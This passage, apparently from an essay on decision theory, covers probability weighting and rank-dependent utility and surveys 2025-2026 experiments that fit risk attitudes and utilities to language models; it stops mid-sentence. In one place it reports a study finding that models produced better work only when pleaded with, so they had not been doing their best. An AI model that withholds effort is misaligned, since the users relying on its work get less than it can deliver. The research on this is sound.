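Most analysts will not go through all this with every client. Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001), in *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use of Expected Utility*, proposed a shortcut. The analyst asks the usual questions, corrects the answers for typical amounts of probability weighting and loss aversion, and recommends whatever maximises expected utility with the corrected numbers. They prefer to resolve the biases in conversation with the client, but they offer the correction for when that isn't possible. In their experiment, the correction removed the discrepancy between standard gambles and certainty equivalents.

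The 2007 paper gives the formula. If the client takes the sure outcome as a reference point and answers p, the corrected utility is

r⁺(p) / [r⁺(p) + λr⁻(1 − p)],

where r⁺ and r⁻ are the weighting functions for gains and losses, and λ says how much more losses count than gains. Tversky and Kahneman's median estimate of λ was 2.25. With their estimates, the average answers about years of life in the table above become 0.31, 0.42 and 0.61. The first is now much closer to the trade-off value of 0.25, but the third has gone from 0.13 too high to 0.14 too low.

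Typical parameter values can also be wrong for a particular client. If a client who maximises expected utility answers 0.5, the correction wrongly lowers the utility to 0.29. Bleichrodt and colleagues note that every study of these parameters has found wide variation between people. Their own experiment, which compared five methods, supports the correction only for questions with a sure outcome. When both options were risky, expected utility gave consistent results without any correction, so an analyst may do better to change the questions than to adjust the answers.

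Suppose, though, that the correction for the example agent is perfect and recovers its real utilities of 0, 1 and 2. The advice can still differ from what the agent prefers:

| Choice | The agent's preference | Expected utility, standard-gamble utilities | Expected utility, corrected utilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1M for sure, or a 60% chance of $5M | $1M | $1M | 60% chance |
| L1 or L2 | L1 | L2 | L2 |
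| 46% chance of $5M, or 40% chance of $5M and 10% chance of $1M | 46% chance | 40% and 10% | 46% chance |

The last row is the best argument for making the correction. Using standard-gamble utilities, the adviser recommends an option that the agent doesn't want and that has the lower expected utility by the agent's real utilities. That is bad advice whether or not one accepts the independence axiom.

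The first two rows are more controversial. Bleichrodt and colleagues treat weighting as a bias, so they would tell the agent to give up its guarantee. If Buchak is right that r can be part of a reasonable way of pursuing one's ends, an adviser who removes it has replaced the client's attitude to risk with someone else's. In that case, the adviser should measure both u and r and recommend the option that maximises risk-weighted expected utility. Better measurement can't decide between these policies, because the dispute is about whether the weighting is a mistake.

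### What the choices determine

If an agent's preferences fit rank-dependent utility and the observer knows enough of them, they determine the utility function u up to a choice of scale and zero point, and the weighting function r completely. Knowing enough of them requires several conditions that real data may not meet.

Lotteries with only one prize above the worst outcome determine utility and the weighting function only up to a common power, however many of them the agent ranks. The trade-off method also needs outcomes that the analyst can adjust finely, such as money or years of life. In a short list of health states, there may be none exactly one step better than x₁. The analyst can then vary the probabilities finely instead, provided that some lotteries have more than one prize above the worst outcome.

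Preferences must stay the same while the analyst measures them. An agent whose r changes between questions, perhaps because it is tired or because the wording has shifted its reference point, can give answers that form a smooth sequence but don't reflect any single set of preferences. The descriptions of the outcomes must also stay the same. The trade-off method uses x₁ in two different lotteries and assumes that its utility is the same in both. If "x₁ from the first lottery" and "x₁ from the second" may have different utilities, as in Pettigrew's redescription of outcomes, the first utility interval may not end where the second begins.

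Real agents also answer the same question differently on different occasions, so the analyst needs a model of noise. A common one makes the odds of choosing one lottery over another depend on the difference between their values, which adds information that the preferences don't contain. Suppose an agent chooses an 80% chance of $5 million over a sure $1 million four times out of five, and we then divide both chances by ten, to 8% and 10%. If the agent's values are p²u(x), the difference between the lotteries shrinks to a hundredth, and a standard version of the model (the logit) predicts that it will choose the $5 million lottery 50.3% of the time. If its values are p√u(x), the difference shrinks only to a tenth, and the prediction is 53.5%. The two descriptions rank all simple lotteries identically, yet a large enough data set will favour one of them, only because the analyst assumed that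 noise depends on differences in value rather than, for instance, ratios. Anyone who fits such a model to the choices of people or language models should check that the result holds under a different assumption about noise.

### One set of choices, several utility functions

Even perfect data on every lottery determine u only relative to a theory. The example agent values a lottery at its squared distance from the "nothing" corner of the triangle. Another theorist could say that the agent values each lottery at the distance itself, which predicts the same choice between every pair of lotteries. But this rule values $1 million for sure at 1 and $5 million for sure at 1.41. If the utility of a prize is the value of getting it for certain, $5 million is then no longer twice as far from nothing in utility as $1 million is. Buchak's theorem doesn't exclude this, because she proves only that u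 is unique among the functions that fit her formula.

A formalist about utility can accept both descriptions. On that view, a utility function is part of a summary of preferences, and whether $1 million is really halfway between nothing and $5 million has no answer outside a particular theory. A formalist may still prefer one summary because it is simpler or easier to extend to new outcomes. But formalism makes it hard to justify correcting a client's utilities and then advising by expected utility. The corrected utilities represent the client's preferences when combined with r, but without r they represent someone else's, and a formalist has no further fact about the client that would make them the right numbers to use.

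For a realist, at most one of the descriptions gets the agent's strength of desire right, and choices alone may not show which. The same limit applies to attempts to infer any agent's goals from its behaviour. Wakker and Deneffe's questions offer some help, since the agent must say how large a gain in one case would make up for a loss in another. If two improvements make up for the same loss, it is natural to think they are equally desirable. This favours utilities of 0, 1 and 2 for the example agent, but only if the desirability of a prize doesn't depend on what the lottery pays in the other case. The agent's choices can't confirm this assumption about desire.

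A realist could also ask people to rate outcomes from 0 to 100. Wakker and Deneffe object that these ratings may not be the numbers to average when choosing between lotteries, even for someone who obeys expected utility perfectly. That is a good reason not to put the ratings straight into the formula, but a realist can still treat them as evidence of how much someone desires an outcome. If the ratings agree with the trade-off utilities and not with the standard gamble, that is some reason to think that part of the person's caution is about risk.

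## Experiments on language models

A learned agent's behaviour comes from training, so there is no utility function to look up. Researchers have to infer its attitude to risk from its choices, as an analyst does with a client. Since 2025 several groups have tried this with large language models. Developers first train such a model to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection, which produces a base model, and then post-train it to follow instructions and answer questions. Researchers can ask a model the same question thousands of times, which would tire a human subject, but its answers can change with the wording, and its training data probably included descriptions of the classic experiments.

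### Utilities fitted to pairs of outcomes

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 18 open-source and 5 proprietary models which of two states of the world they would prefer. The list of 500 outcomes ran from receiving a kayak to a 10% fall in global poverty. The models had to answer "A" or "B", and saw each pair in both orders. The researchers then fitted a Thurstonian model, which treats the utility of each option x as a random draw from a bell curve with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x). The probability of choosing x over y is

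P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The fitted utilities predicted choices better in larger models, and in the largest ones fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle.

Some of the options were lotteries, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing. Mazeika and colleagues compared each lottery's fitted utility with the expected utility of its outcomes. The average gap was smaller in models with higher scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. The same held when the model had to judge the probabilities itself, such as the chance of a party winning an election. For these lotteries, the gap and the MMLU score had a correlation of −0.68.

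The spacing of the utilities comes from how consistently the model chooses. If it picks A over B 76% of the time and B over C 76% of the time, and all three have the same variance, then B lies halfway between A and C. Testing whether the model finds an even chance of A or C as good as B is therefore not circular, whereas it would be if the utilities came from standard gambles. The result still depends on the assumed shape of the noise.

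A bigger weakness is that an average gap doesn't show whether an agent values gambles above or below their expected utility. An even chance of two outcomes with utilities 0 and 1 has an expected utility of 0.5. The example agent values it at 0.25, and an agent with r(p) = 1 − (1 − p)² values it at 0.75, so both have a gap of 0.25. With Prelec's inverse-S function at γ = 0.65, the value is 0.45, and noise could easily hide a gap of 0.05. Larger models come closer to expected utility by this measure, but they may still weight probabilities.

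### Fitting a weighting function

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*, fitted a weighting function directly. They gave seven models the two-outcome lotteries that Tanaka and colleagues had used with people in 2010, sampled each answer repeatedly and looked for the parameters that made the observed choices most likely. They took utility to be x^σ for gains and −λ(−x)^σ for losses, with the weighting function

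r(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ).

Five of the models met their standards for a usable fit. The table converts each fitted γ into weights.

| Chooser | γ | Weight of a 10% chance | Weight of a 50% chance | Weight of a 90% chance | Loss aversion λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (2010 benchmark) | 0.685 | 17% | 45% | 77% | 2.63 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.577 | 19% | 40% | 68% | 0.57 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.645 | 0.03% | 13% | 76% | 0.01 |
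| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.867 | 13% | 49% | 86% | 1.21 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 2.888 | 0.1% | 21% | 82% | 4.00 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.814 | 14% | 49% | 84% | 1.50 |

Three of the models have inverse-S weighting curves, though two of these curves are nearly straight. The other two models give small chances almost no weight. GPT-5-Mini treats even chances and large chances much like the example agent, which gives them weights of 25% and 81%.

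These numbers are unreliable measurements of r. Qwen2.5-7B has the smallest prediction error of the seven models, but its fit improves on random guessing by only 0.116 on a scale where 1 is perfect. A model that chose the same side about 70% of the time, regardless of the lotteries, could have the same error and fit. Qwen2.5-7B's λ of 0.01 would mean that it gives losses almost no weight, and Wang, Lin and colleagues call this an irregular boundary value.

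Another problem is that the formula for noise makes the log-odds of a choice equal to the difference in value, with no separate parameter for how noisy the model is. If utility is the square root of money, $100 and $81 have values of 10 and 9, so the formula predicts that a chooser will take the $100 only 73% of the time. With the same amounts in cents, the values are 100 and 90, and the prediction is over 99.99%. A model that chooses consistently may therefore need odd values of σ, λ or γ to fit. The researchers also forbade the two reasoning models, GPT-5-Mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash, to calculate expected values.

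The experimenters then replaced the numbers with expressions such as "likely" and "doubtful". To measure what probability a model assigned to "likely", they offered it a choice between a "likely" chance of a prize and a numerical chance of the same prize, and varied the number until the model chose each equally often. This is a sound design, because probability weighting doesn't affect a choice between two chances at the same prize. When they used the expressions in the original lotteries, choices became less consistent and the fitted parameters changed. But the probabilities had changed too, since the experimenters had to use the closest pair of expressions and rescale their meanings to add up to 100%. A model may also assign "likely" a different probability in a new context. This is good evidence that fitted parameters don't carry over from numbers to words, but weaker evidence that the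 attitude to risk itself is unstable.

Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, gave six open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters randomly generated pairs of lotteries, such as an even chance of $100 or $200 against a 60% chance of $120 and a 40% chance of $140. They fitted many families of utility function and checked the predictions on new pairs. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was the most predictable of the six, at 93.9%, although it was one of the two models that prospect theory failed to fit in the study by Wang, Lin and colleagues.

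The disagreement must come from the lotteries, prompts or statistics, because the model can't explain it. One study counted correct predictions, while the other also judged how well the formula predicted the frequency of each choice. A model that chooses consistently can do well on the first measure and badly on the second, especially if the noise formula is too rigid. Wang, Li and Chen didn't fit a weighting function, and a flexible utility curve can account for much of the effect of probability weighting, so their result doesn't show that the model follows expected utility.

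### Coin flips and portfolios

Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, used simpler gambles. Nine post-trained models chose between an even-chance gamble and a sure amount, with gains and losses of £0.20 to £12. Each model played 30 simulated participants, who each made 90 choices. Five models took the gamble at least 94% of the time when it had the higher expected value and at most 10% when it had the lower. GPT-4o-mini took the gamble with the lower expected value 54% of the time. When the expected values were equal, most models chose the sure amount more often.

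The fitted loss aversion λ lay between 0.88 and 1.59, well below the usual human estimate of about 2. But choices over even-chance bets can't distinguish loss aversion from probability weighting. An agent with linear utility and no loss aversion accepts an even-chance bet to win G or lose L when r(½)G > [1 − r(½)]L. A researcher who ignores weighting will report that agent's λ as [1 − r(½)]/r(½), which is 3 for the example agent. If weighting alone explained the fitted values for the nine models, their r(½) would lie between 0.39 and 0.53. So most of them are probably much less pessimistic about coin flips than the example agent, but an inverse-S function with r(½) at about 0.45 would be well within that range.

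Marks and Vollberg also asked the models to rate how each gain or loss would feel, on a scale from −50 to 50. A realist about utility might use such ratings to separate desire from caution. When the models saw one amount at a time, their ratings rose steeply and then flattened, with exponents of 0.01 to 0.37, and eight of the nine rated gains more intensely than equal losses. When two of the models rated all the amounts in one prompt, their ratings became nearly linear, with exponents between 0.87 and 0.98. A model's rating of an outcome therefore depends heavily on what else is in the prompt. The ratings also didn't reliably explain choices better than the amounts of money did.

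In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had twelve models choose between investments described only by an expected return and a standard deviation, and answer with a single letter. A language model scores every possible next piece of text before producing one, and the gap between the scores for "A" and "B" determines the odds of choosing each. The researchers could read this gap directly in open models but had to estimate it from many sampled answers in proprietary ones.

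All twelve models were risk averse, to degrees that differed between developers. Their rankings were transitive and changed smoothly with return and risk. But an investment's score could change when it was moved to another place on the menu or when a third, plainly worse investment was added. The effect of adding a worse investment violates the "independence of irrelevant alternatives", which concerns additions to a menu and is separate from the independence axiom for lotteries.

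The design can't separate r from u, because the model isn't given the probability of any outcome. If returns follow a bell curve, the example agent with linear utility scores an investment at its expected return minus 0.56 standard deviations. It would look risk averse here, though all its caution comes from r. Buchanan and Foster assume a quadratic utility function, so they attribute the caution to u.

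### Gains and losses in stories

Experiments that present risk in a story report much larger effects. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (Payne, 2025) tested GPT-4o, o3, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 with and without extended reasoning. Each scenario offered 0.5 points for certain, a 50% chance of 1 point or a 25% chance of 2 points, all with the same expected value. One version of each scenario described the points as gains and the other as prevented losses. Payne scored the options 0, 1 and 2 for riskiness and compared the averages over 25 runs of each version per model, without fitting a function.

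| Scenario | Safe option chosen, gain version | Safe option chosen, loss version |
|---|---|---|
| Championship game | 89% | 8% |
| Border dispute | 68% | 25% |
| Business merger | 62% | 66% |
| Career change | 42% | 87% |

Prospect theory predicts more risk-taking in the loss version. Results in the first two scenarios fit this prediction, the merger scenario shows almost no effect, and the career-change scenario shows the opposite effect.

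Expected utility explains the championship result at least as well as prospect theory does, even though the result looks like the best evidence for prospect theory. In the gain version, the game is tied with two minutes left. Half a point for certain wins the title, while the risky plays win it only 50% or 25% of the time. In the loss version, the team is 15 points behind, and a deficit half a point smaller is worth nothing to anyone who wants to win. GPT-4o gave roughly this reason for gambling. The same points affect the chance of winning differently in the two versions, so the choices don't show loss aversion or probability weighting.

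When Payne gave GPT-4o and o3 the problem in mathematical notation, the answer was indifference in 396 of 400 runs. When forced to choose, both models always took the certain option. The first result is less impressive given that o3's printed reasoning starts from a linear value function, which implies indifference. The second suggests a mild preference for certainty when the options are otherwise equal, much like the one Marks and Vollberg found.

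The strong framing effects in Payne's stories and the weak loss aversion in coin flips need not conflict. The experiments used different models, but wording more likely explains the difference, because Payne's models changed direction between stories with identical numbers. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) reports that describing a second-price auction in terms of losses made models underbid more, whereas a simple account of loss aversion predicts higher bids. The average shortfall from the best bid, which is the item's value to the bidder, rose from 2.67 to 3.44.

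### What the lotteries could reveal

Most of these experiments were not designed to detect probability weighting, and their results can't settle whether language models do it.

| Study | What the models chose between | What it can reveal about r |
|---|---|---|
| Mazeika and colleagues | Outcomes and lotteries | The average size of departures from expected utility, but not their direction |
| Wang, Lin and colleagues | Two-outcome lotteries | A curve, if the assumed formulas for utility and noise are right |
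| Wang, Li and Chen | Random lotteries | Possibly a curve, but the analysis fits only utility |
| Marks and Vollberg | Even-chance gambles and sure amounts | At most r(½), mixed with loss aversion |
| Buchanan and Foster | Average returns and standard deviations | Nothing separate from utility |
| Payne | Options with equal expected value, in stories | Nothing separate from utility and wording |

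*Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the sure amounts that models accept in place of a lottery to estimate separate probability-weighting parameters for gains and losses. But if each lottery has only one nonzero outcome, these amounts aren't enough to separate utility from weighting, and the split between them comes from the formulas assumed for each.

*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) tests the independence axiom directly, by checking whether a model's preference between two lotteries stays the same when both are mixed with a third. However, the prompt tells the model to maximise money, so a violation is a failure to follow that instruction. Without the instruction, a model that passes the test may have quite different preferences.

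### Noise, arithmetic and familiar answers

Even a well-chosen pair of lotteries needs a good account of noise. For every expected utility maximiser, the difference in value between L1 and L2 equals the difference between L3 and L4. If the odds of each choice depend only on that difference, the share of answers favouring L1 over L2 must equal the share favouring L3 over L4. Noise alone can't produce a gap between these shares. (It can in the common-ratio problem, where scaling down the chances pulls the share towards 50%.)

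The gap can be small, though. If the example agent's log-odds are ten times the difference in value, it chooses L1 over L2 in 52.5% of runs and L3 over L4 in 48%. An experimenter would need about 1,000 answers to each question for the gap to reach two standard errors. Payne's 25 runs per version were enough for the very large effects in his stories but would be far too few to detect this gap.

A preference for the option listed first is another kind of noise. Mazeika and colleagues showed each pair in both orders, which cancels out this preference when the results are averaged. But a model that always answers "A" then looks exactly indifferent, so researchers also need to check the results for each order separately.

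Arithmetic errors can also look like an attitude to risk. A model that multiplies badly and a model that weights probabilities may both choose the lottery with the lower expected value. If the experimenter states the expected values, only the first model has a reason to change its answer. Bad arithmetic doesn't explain Payne's framing effects, at least for o3. It worked out the expected values correctly in about 85% of the military runs and still took more risk in the loss versions.

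Another difficulty is that the Allais lotteries appear in many textbooks, usually next to the choices that most people make, so a model may simply reproduce those choices. Changing the prizes would help to test for this. With the utility curve used earlier to illustrate the trade-off method, the example agent makes the Allais choices only if the top prize is between about $1.45 million and $20.7 million. Below that range it chooses L1 and L3, and above it L2 and L4. A model that chose L1 and L4 whether the top prize was $1.1 million or $1 billion would be repeating an answer or following some rule that ignores the size of the prize.

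Two studies from 2026 use this kind of variation. *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions* (2026) asks models to bid for the St Petersburg game, then changes the game's structure to test whether a bid that looks human comes from a coherent way of valuing the game. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) offers ChatGPT and Qwen an even chance of 10 "Tenits" or 10 "Tanas", two invented currencies. The alternative is 10 Tenits for certain in one question and 10 Tanas for certain in another. Whatever the currencies are worth, neither an expected utility maximiser nor a rank-dependent agent would rank the lottery below both sure options. A model that strictly preferred the sure option in both questions would be imitating caution without a reason for it. To test imitation more directly, the study also shows models the results of loss-averse or gain-seeking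 human samples before they choose.

Even a genuine Allais pattern would not show which axiom was violated. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) cites Isaac Levi's 1986 explanation, in which the chooser can't fully compare the lotteries and so violates completeness instead of independence. This explanation could apply to language models, since forcing them to answer may hide many gaps in their preferences.

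### Base models, post-training and scale

Post-training seems to make choices under risk more orderly, though the evidence comes from small models. Wang, Li and Chen could predict 70% and 75% of the choices of two base models, compared with 94% and 83% for the instruction-tuned versions of the same models. They could predict 74% of choices for a version of Qwen trained on mathematics and 60% for a version of Llama trained on a reasoning model's output. Accuracy may be low because a model answers almost at random, or because it follows a stable rule that no utility function captures, such as probability weighting. Asking the same questions again would distinguish these two cases, because a model with a stable rule would repeat its answers.

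Instruction-tuned models were also easier to steer. On a standard questionnaire about financial risk, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B scored 21 when told to be cautious and 31 when told to be aggressive. The tuned version scored 15 and 42 with the same prompts. Since one sentence can shift a model's default attitude to risk this far, that attitude depends on the prompt as well as the model. Further training can set it more firmly. Buchanan and Foster trained an open model towards chosen levels of risk aversion, and its choices closely matched the targets.

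There is little evidence about how base models treat risk. The base model that Marks and Vollberg tested, Llama-3.1-405B, gave stronger ratings to gains than to losses, as most post-trained models did, so post-training is probably not the only source of that asymmetry. But they report only the base model's ratings, which don't show how it would choose between gambles.

The effect of scale is also less clear than some of the studies suggest. Mazeika and colleagues found a steady trend towards expected utility across 23 models, but larger models usually differ in their training data and post-training too. Wang, Lin and colleagues conclude that larger models fit prospect theory better, but within the Qwen2.5 family the 14-billion-parameter model fitted worse than the 7-billion one, and only the 32-billion model fitted better than both on the measure that compares fit with guessing. The two trends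 are compatible, since expected utility is the special case of prospect theory with r(p) = p and no loss aversion. Extended reasoning made no consistent difference in Payne's stories.

### Utilities that fail to motivate

A utility function that predicts a model's answers may still predict little of the model's other behavior. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities for seven instruction-tuned models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. The models chose between riskless outcomes, which were either policies or numbers of lives saved among different nationalities, religions and animal species. The fitted utilities predicted an average of 94.4% of choices between held-out pairs, and at least 88.9% for every model and type of outcome.

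The researchers then offered the same outcomes as incentives. They asked each model to write an essay, a grant abstract, a report on a technical failure or a translation, and told it that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its work was judged the best. The outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking in one version of the prompt and from the bottom third in the other. Three other language models compared the two pieces of work without seeing the incentives. Across 8,400 pairs, with ties left out, the work for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 48.7% to 53.6%. No combination of model and task showed a reliable effect.

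The judges could detect differences in quality. Adding a plea for effort to the prompt produced the better piece 76.8% of the time, with a reliable effect in 25 of 28 combinations. Calling the model "world-class" instead of "skilled" also improved the work. The work got worse when success was tied to a harmful cause, so the models did not entirely ignore the sponsor's plans.

A plea for effort improved the models' work even though success would already fund care at a children's hospital, so they had not been doing their best. This answers a possible objection that an agent with no aversion to effort should do its best for any good outcome, and so should not work better for the one it prefers. Probability weighting doesn't explain the result. The incentive depends on the work winning, but for any strictly increasing weighting function r, a higher chance of a better outcome is worth more.

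What the fitted utilities measure depends on what counts as a preference. If a preference is only a disposition to choose when asked, these models have preferences, and very orderly ones. These preferences also extend to some degree beyond forced choices. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. But if a preference is a desire strong enough to make an agent work harder for what it ranks higher, Zhou and Ackerman's results are evidence against the models having preferences. A formalist about utility can accept this by applying the utility function only to the kind of choice it was fitted to. A realist who interprets the utilities as strengths of desire needs evidence from behaviour outside the questionnaire.

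Similarly, a weighting function r fitted to a model's answers about lotteries may predict its answers to more questions about lotteries, but not the risks it takes when it manages money or carries out a long task. None of the experiments described here tests whether r predicts those risks.

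## Choosing a utility function for a learned agent

Zhou and Ackerman's fitted utilities predicted answers well but barely predicted effort, so a utility function can serve one purpose and fail at another. An observer may want one to predict a system's choices, to describe what the system wants, or to give a second system a goal to pursue on the first one's behalf. Programmers who write a utility function into a system can look it up. A learned agent contains only the numbers that training adjusted, and none of them is labelled as the utility of $1 million, so the observer has to choose a description. If the agent weights probabilities, there are at least five kinds to choose from.

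### Five descriptions of one agent

An agent is usually described as maximising expected utility with random error. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) report in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that researchers in inverse reinforcement learning, the field that infers goals from behaviour, mostly assume this model.

This treats every departure from expected utility as noise. The example agent's departures are systematic, so its fitted utilities depend on which questions the observer asks. Suppose $0 has utility 0 and $1 million has utility 1. Fitting the agent's choices between lotteries with a single prize gives $5 million a utility of 1.41, which wrongly predicts that the agent will choose L2 over L1. Now suppose the observer asks only about the two Allais pairs, and the agent chooses L1 and L4 every time. Under expected utility, the first lottery's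 value minus the second's is the same in both pairs, so the best fit sets this difference to zero. That gives $5 million a utility of 1.1 and predicts that the agent will choose each lottery half the time, although its answers never vary.

These numbers follow a general rule. For small changes to a lottery that pays nothing with probability x and $5 million with probability y, the fitted utility of $5 million is 1 + y/(1 − x). The fraction is the probability that the agent gets the top prize if it wins anything, so the fitted utility can be anywhere between 1 and 2. Asking more questions of the same kind makes the estimate more precise but doesn't make it hold for other lotteries.

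An observer who fits u and r together, for instance with the trade-off method, recovers utilities of 0, 1 and 2 and r(p) = p². This works only if the agent is rank-dependent and its preferences don't change during the questioning. In *A Noise-Robust Elicit-to-Optimize Framework for Distortion Riskmetrics via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Liu and Wei (2026) give a method for finding r that allows for mistakes in the agent's answers. They start with a finite list of candidate weighting functions, ask the agent to choose between two portfolios, update the probability of each candidate and use the result to pick the next question. They prove that some question separates any two candidates that aren't multiples of each other, and that the error shrinks exponentially with the number of questions.

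But they assume that utility is proportional to money, so all of the agent's caution has to be attributed to r. Under that assumption, the example agent's choices between single-prize lotteries give r(p) = p^4.64, with $5 million five times as good as $1 million. This description correctly predicts both Allais choices. But it wrongly predicts that the agent will prefer a sure $1 million to a lottery with a 30% chance of $5 million, a 67% chance of $1 million and a 3% chance of nothing. The agent actually chooses the lottery, which it values at 1.03, compared with 1 for the sure $1 million.

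Redescribing the outcomes restores expected utility without r. It makes no predictions unless the new utilities are restricted, and under Pettigrew's restriction it makes the same predictions as u and r. Redescription is most convincing when evidence other than the choices, such as a person's regret, shows that the agent cares about the difference between the redescribed outcomes. A language model's statement that it would regret missing a million is weak evidence, because such statements change so much with the rest of the prompt.

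A more cautious observer keeps only the ranking of guaranteed outcomes: $5 million, then $1 million, then nothing. There is some reason to trust the ranking more than the strength of the preferences. In Buchanan and Foster's experiments, the order in which models ranked investments was fairly stable, while the strength of preference shifted with the layout of the menu. We can predict from the ranking that the agent will choose a lottery over one that it stochastically dominates. But neither lottery in either Allais pair dominates the other, so we can't use the ranking to predict those choices, and it would be of little use to a system that had to take risks for the agent.

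The remaining option is to use the choices that the agent would endorse on reflection. The example agent might decide, with Buchak, that its weighting is reasonable, or it might accept Savage's argument and so switch from L1 to L2. If it accepts Savage's argument, its utilities still depend on which of its old judgements it keeps. If it still considers $1 million as good as a 70.7% chance of $5 million, the utility of $5 million is 1.41. If it still considers the step from $0 to $1 million as large as the step from $1 million to $5 million, the utility is 2. Only in the second case would it give up $1 million for a 60% chance of $5 million.

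| Description | Utility of $5M, if $1M has utility 1 | L1 or L2 | L3 or L4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility, fitted to single-prize lotteries | 1.41 | L2 | L4 |
| Expected utility, fitted to the Allais pairs | 1.1 | Either | Either |
| u and r together | 2 | L1 | L4 |
| Redescribed outcomes | 2 for sure, 0.2 from L2 or L4 | L1 | L4 |
| Ranking of certain outcomes | More than 1 | No prediction | No prediction |
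| Reflection that endorses weighting | 2 | L1 | L4 |
| Reflection that endorses independence | 1.41 or 2 | L2 | L4 |

The table makes the joint fit look better than it should, because the example agent is rank-dependent by construction. A real model may follow some other rule, so anyone who fits u and r to one kind of lottery should test the result on another kind. Reflection is also harder to use with a language model than with a person. If one sentence in the prompt can change the model's attitude to risk, the view it reaches on reflection may depend only on which argument it read last.

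### Goals and ways of pursuing them

Fitting u and r assumes that the observer already knows roughly how the agent turns its goals into choices. Armstrong and Mindermann drop that assumption. They describe an agent by a reward function, which specifies what the agent wants, and a "planner", which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all the agent's biases. The observer sees only the behaviour, and Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, given a suitable planner. The proof takes one line, since a planner could produce that behaviour whatever the reward function is.

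All of the following fit everything that the example agent does:

| What the agent wants | How it pursues it |
|---|---|
| Money, with utilities 0, 1 and 2 | Maximises rank-dependent utility with r(p) = p² |
| To avoid money, with utilities 0, −1 and −2 | Reverses the sign of its utilities, then does the same |
| Nothing | Picks L1, L4 and so on out of habit |
| To perform whatever act it in fact performs | Takes the act with the highest immediate reward |

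Choosing the simplest description doesn't help, as Armstrong and Mindermann show. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. A short calculation derives the agent's behaviour from any correct description of it, and a few more lines of code turn that behaviour into either of the last two rows. Those rows are therefore always close to the minimum length, and the reversed agent requires little more than two extra minus signs.

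They also conjecture that a description of a human that other people would find reasonable is much longer than these. It would have to record each bias in detail, including why an irrelevant number seems to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They acknowledge that their argument is qualitative. The example agent is so simple that its sensible description is probably about as short as the silly ones.

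Watching the agent in more situations doesn't remove the problem. If an assistant knows nothing about the planner, then whatever it does, some reward function that fits the evidence makes its shortfall at least half the worst possible shortfall.

This is compatible with Buchak's theorem that choices determine both u and r, because her axioms fix the form of the planner in advance. Armstrong and Mindermann call such additions "normative assumptions", because they define what counts as approximately rational and can't be derived from observation. Classifying r as one of the agent's goals or one of its biases requires an assumption of this kind. Armstrong and Mindermann cite Slovic and Tversky's experiment on the Allais problem as part of their evidence that judgements of rationality vary.

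If we assume that the agent wants more money and that r is increasing, we can discard the reversed agent. Even knowing the reward function doesn't fully determine the agent's utility function. *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes* (2024) treats the reward as known and infers only how utility curves with it, and finds that a set of different curves can still explain the agent's behaviour. The observer can also vary the environment. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review, cites a proof that with enough variety in how actions lead to new situations, an inferred reward carries over to other environments even if the observer hasn't fully identified it. This result still assumes the form of the planner.

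*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) lists the conditions under which experiments alone could reveal a goal. The agent must maximise utility perfectly and generalise perfectly to new environments, the environment must be fully observable, and the observer must be free to design new tests. According to the paper, these conditions are unlikely to hold for agents built on language models. It therefore assesses behaviour against the agent's internal beliefs as well as the facts.

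Beliefs matter because they can affect choices in the same way as an attitude to risk. Suppose an expected utility maximiser with utilities 0, 1 and 2 believes that the experimenter will secretly draw every lottery twice and pay the worse result. It will make all the same choices as the example agent. A system trained on thousands of warnings about free money could plausibly hold that belief. Asking both agents for a forecast would distinguish them, since the suspicious one expects L4 to pay out 1% of the time and the other expects 10%. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies more generally which actions remain possible in a new situation when an agent's behaviour doesn't reveal exactly what it believes about the world.

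Researchers can inspect learned agents in ways they can't inspect people, but they still have to interpret the measurements. Buchanan and Foster treat a model's internal score for the answer "A" as the utility of option A. A score for giving an answer is uncomfortably close to the last row of the table above, where the agent wants only to do what it does. Treating the score as the value of a lottery requires a further assumption about why the model gives that answer.

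### Where probability weighting could come from

In reinforcement learning, a system tries different actions, receives numerical rewards and changes to get a higher average reward. An average is linear in probability, but this doesn't guarantee that the training produces expected utility maximisers.

The conclusion holds at most for choices like those in training. Suppose each training choice is between a chance p of a reward of 1 and a chance q of a reward of 2. An agent that maximises average reward picks the larger prize when p/q is below 2, and the example agent picks it when p/q is below 1.41. If p/q never falls between 1.41 and 2 in training, both rules earn the same reward, so training doesn't favour either one. The trained system could then choose L1 and L4 when it first encounters the Allais lotteries in use.

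When a language model says which lottery it would take, usually nobody plays the lottery, and the model's reward depends on its answer. If human raters like cautious advice, the model can maximise its average reward by recommending L1 and L4. Its training would still be linear in the probabilities of its own rewards, not the ones in the question. A model trained only to imitate human text can also recommend L1 and L4, because it learns how people talk about risk.

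Developers can also train a system to weight probabilities on purpose. If G is the total reward from one attempt at a task, and G is never negative, the objective is
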